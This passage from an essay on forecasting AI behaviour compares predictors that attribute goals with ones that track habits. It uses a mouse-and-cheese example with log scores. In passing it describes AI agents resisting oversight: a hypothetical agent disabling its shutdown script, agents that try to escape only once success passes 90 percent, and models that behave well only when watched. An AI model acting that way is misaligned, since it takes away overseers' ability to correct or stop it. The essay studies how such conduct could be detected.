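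Forecasts made this way don't require a theory of intent, but some of the categories they count still do. To decide whether a reply was deceptive, a grader often has to read the model's reasoning for signs of intent, and Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less openly.

### What the forecasts take for granted

Both methods assume that future inputs will resemble the ones already sampled. Jones and colleagues state this as a condition and don't study what happens when it fails. Williams and colleagues say their forecasts are conditional on the sampled conversations, and that the results should not be read as evidence of robustness to a sudden change in what models can do.

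People who want to study goals reply that two models could behave alike on nearly all ordinary inputs even if one aims to benefit users and the other behaves well only because it expects someone to check. If the two behaved differently in one conversation in 10 million, a replay of a million conversations would have about a 90 percent chance of containing no such case.

Jones and colleagues' method might not find the difference either, because it needs test queries that come close to producing misbehaviour. If the second model becomes steadily more likely to misbehave as supervision weakens, the riskiest test queries will show the trend. If it behaves perfectly until it is confident that nobody is watching, there will be no trend to extrapolate. The consistent agents showed a similar threshold, never trying to escape until their chance of success passed 90 percent.

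Williams and colleagues suggest that a forecaster could deliberately oversample dangerous situations and correct for it, but somebody has to guess which situations are dangerous. A hypothesis about a goal, even if it is only shorthand, helps narrow an enormous number of situations to a few to examine. Someone who suspects that a model cares about being checked would look for conversations in which the monitoring has failed.

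Some of the people most worried about dangerous AI goals use a behaviourist definition of wanting, which doesn't rely on inner goals. They say a system wants an outcome if it keeps turning back towards that outcome whatever obstacle gets in its way. A good chess program wants checkmate in this sense, because it gets there against many different defences. They argue that long tasks require such wanting, because plans keep running into surprises and a system that drifted off course after each one would rarely finish anything. They add that the outcome a system steers towards need not be the one its developers intended.

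On this definition, an AI system can be dangerous without a hidden objective, so Belrose and Pope's doubts about goal slots are irrelevant. The definition is also easy to test, because an evaluator can add obstacles and watch how the system responds. Models that complete tasks worth a week of human work must recover from many surprises, so they already want things in this sense for as long as a task lasts. One commenter on RobertM's post makes a related objection to the "Hot Mess" result, asking how agents could be getting less coherent when companies are competing to make them work for longer. The two trends are compatible, because a model can fail less often while a growing share of its remaining failures comes from random variation.

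An agent's pursuit of a goal during one task is weak evidence that it has that goal across tasks. An agent that works around every obstacle to finishing its reports may switch just as readily to invoices when its user changes the instruction. To show that it has a more lasting goal, an evaluator would have to find an outcome that it keeps pursuing under many different instructions.

### Letting the two kinds of predictor compete

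The dispute is partly about whether attributing goals improves predictions, and researchers could settle that part by experiment. They would fit one predictor that uses a goal and one that doesn't to the same records of behaviour, then compare them in new situations without further adjustment. They could score each predictor by the average logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, as MacDermott and colleagues do. Scores closer to zero are better.

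Suppose a wall with a gap at the top divides a room. A mouse starts on the left, the cheese is on the right, and the mouse heads up towards the gap in 95 of 100 runs. The goal-free predictor records how often the mouse goes up. The goal-based predictor uses the rule that the mouse takes the shortest open route to the cheese 95 percent of the time. Their forecasts are identical until someone blocks the gap and opens another at the bottom, where the mouse can see it. In 20 new runs, the mouse goes down 18 times.

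| Predictor | Chance it gave to going down | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 95 percent | −0.35 |
| Habit | 5 percent | −2.70 |
| Coin flip | 50 percent | −0.69 |

Predictions based on the goal are much more accurate than those based on the habit, which do much worse than a coin flip. If the mouse had kept running up to the blocked gap, the result would have been the reverse.

Rewording a prompt can produce evidence that favours a forecast based on an agent's habits over one based on its goal. Suppose that an agent told to "finish all fifty reports" disables its shutdown script in 12 of 100 runs, and that an agent told "please make sure all fifty reports get finished" does so in 2 of 100. Both prompts ask for the same outcome, so a forecast based only on the agent's goal has to be the same for both, at the average rate of 7 percent. A goal-free forecast can use the wording and predict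 a rate of 2 percent for requests with "please". The developer then asks the agent to "please make sure all the invoices get sent", and it disables the script in 2 of 100 runs. That result is about 14 times as probable under the goal-free forecast.

A realist might respond that the agent treats polite requests as less urgent. This is a fair hypothesis if it also predicts something new, for instance that adding "there's no rush" will lower the rate too. Otherwise it only redescribes the habit, and some goal can be made to fit any past behaviour.

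The same agent could easily have a goal that predicts how it handles obstacles and habits that predict how it responds to wording. Researchers would then learn where each kind of predictor works. They could also add a goal to a goal-free predictor and see whether the forecasts improve. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues did much the same with propensities, and their forecasts improved slightly on unfamiliar benchmarks.

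For a fair comparison, someone other than the people who built the predictors should choose the new situations, because testing only with moved walls would favour predictions based on goals, and testing only with rewordings would favour those based on habits. It may also be hard to keep the goal-free predictor free of goals. If it learned from thousands of rooms, it would probably learn that the mouse goes through whichever gap leads to the cheese, which Dennett would describe as finding the mouse's goal.

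Running the model itself is the strongest alternative to predicting its behaviour from a goal. A developer can often put a new model in a copy of the new situation and watch what it does, as in a replay. Where the copy is good, a prediction based on a goal can hardly be more accurate. Attributing a goal could help in situations that nobody can stage, because they are too dangerous or because the model would recognise them as tests, but nobody can check those predictions beforehand.

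Researchers could use past records to compare predictors that attribute goals with predictors that don't. Companies have records from before and after they gave models new tools. A research group could fit both kinds of predictor to the earlier records and forecast the later ones without seeing them. Williams and colleagues already have much of what this would need, but they compared their forecasts only with OpenAI's test of difficult prompts and with the previous model's rates, neither of which uses a goal.
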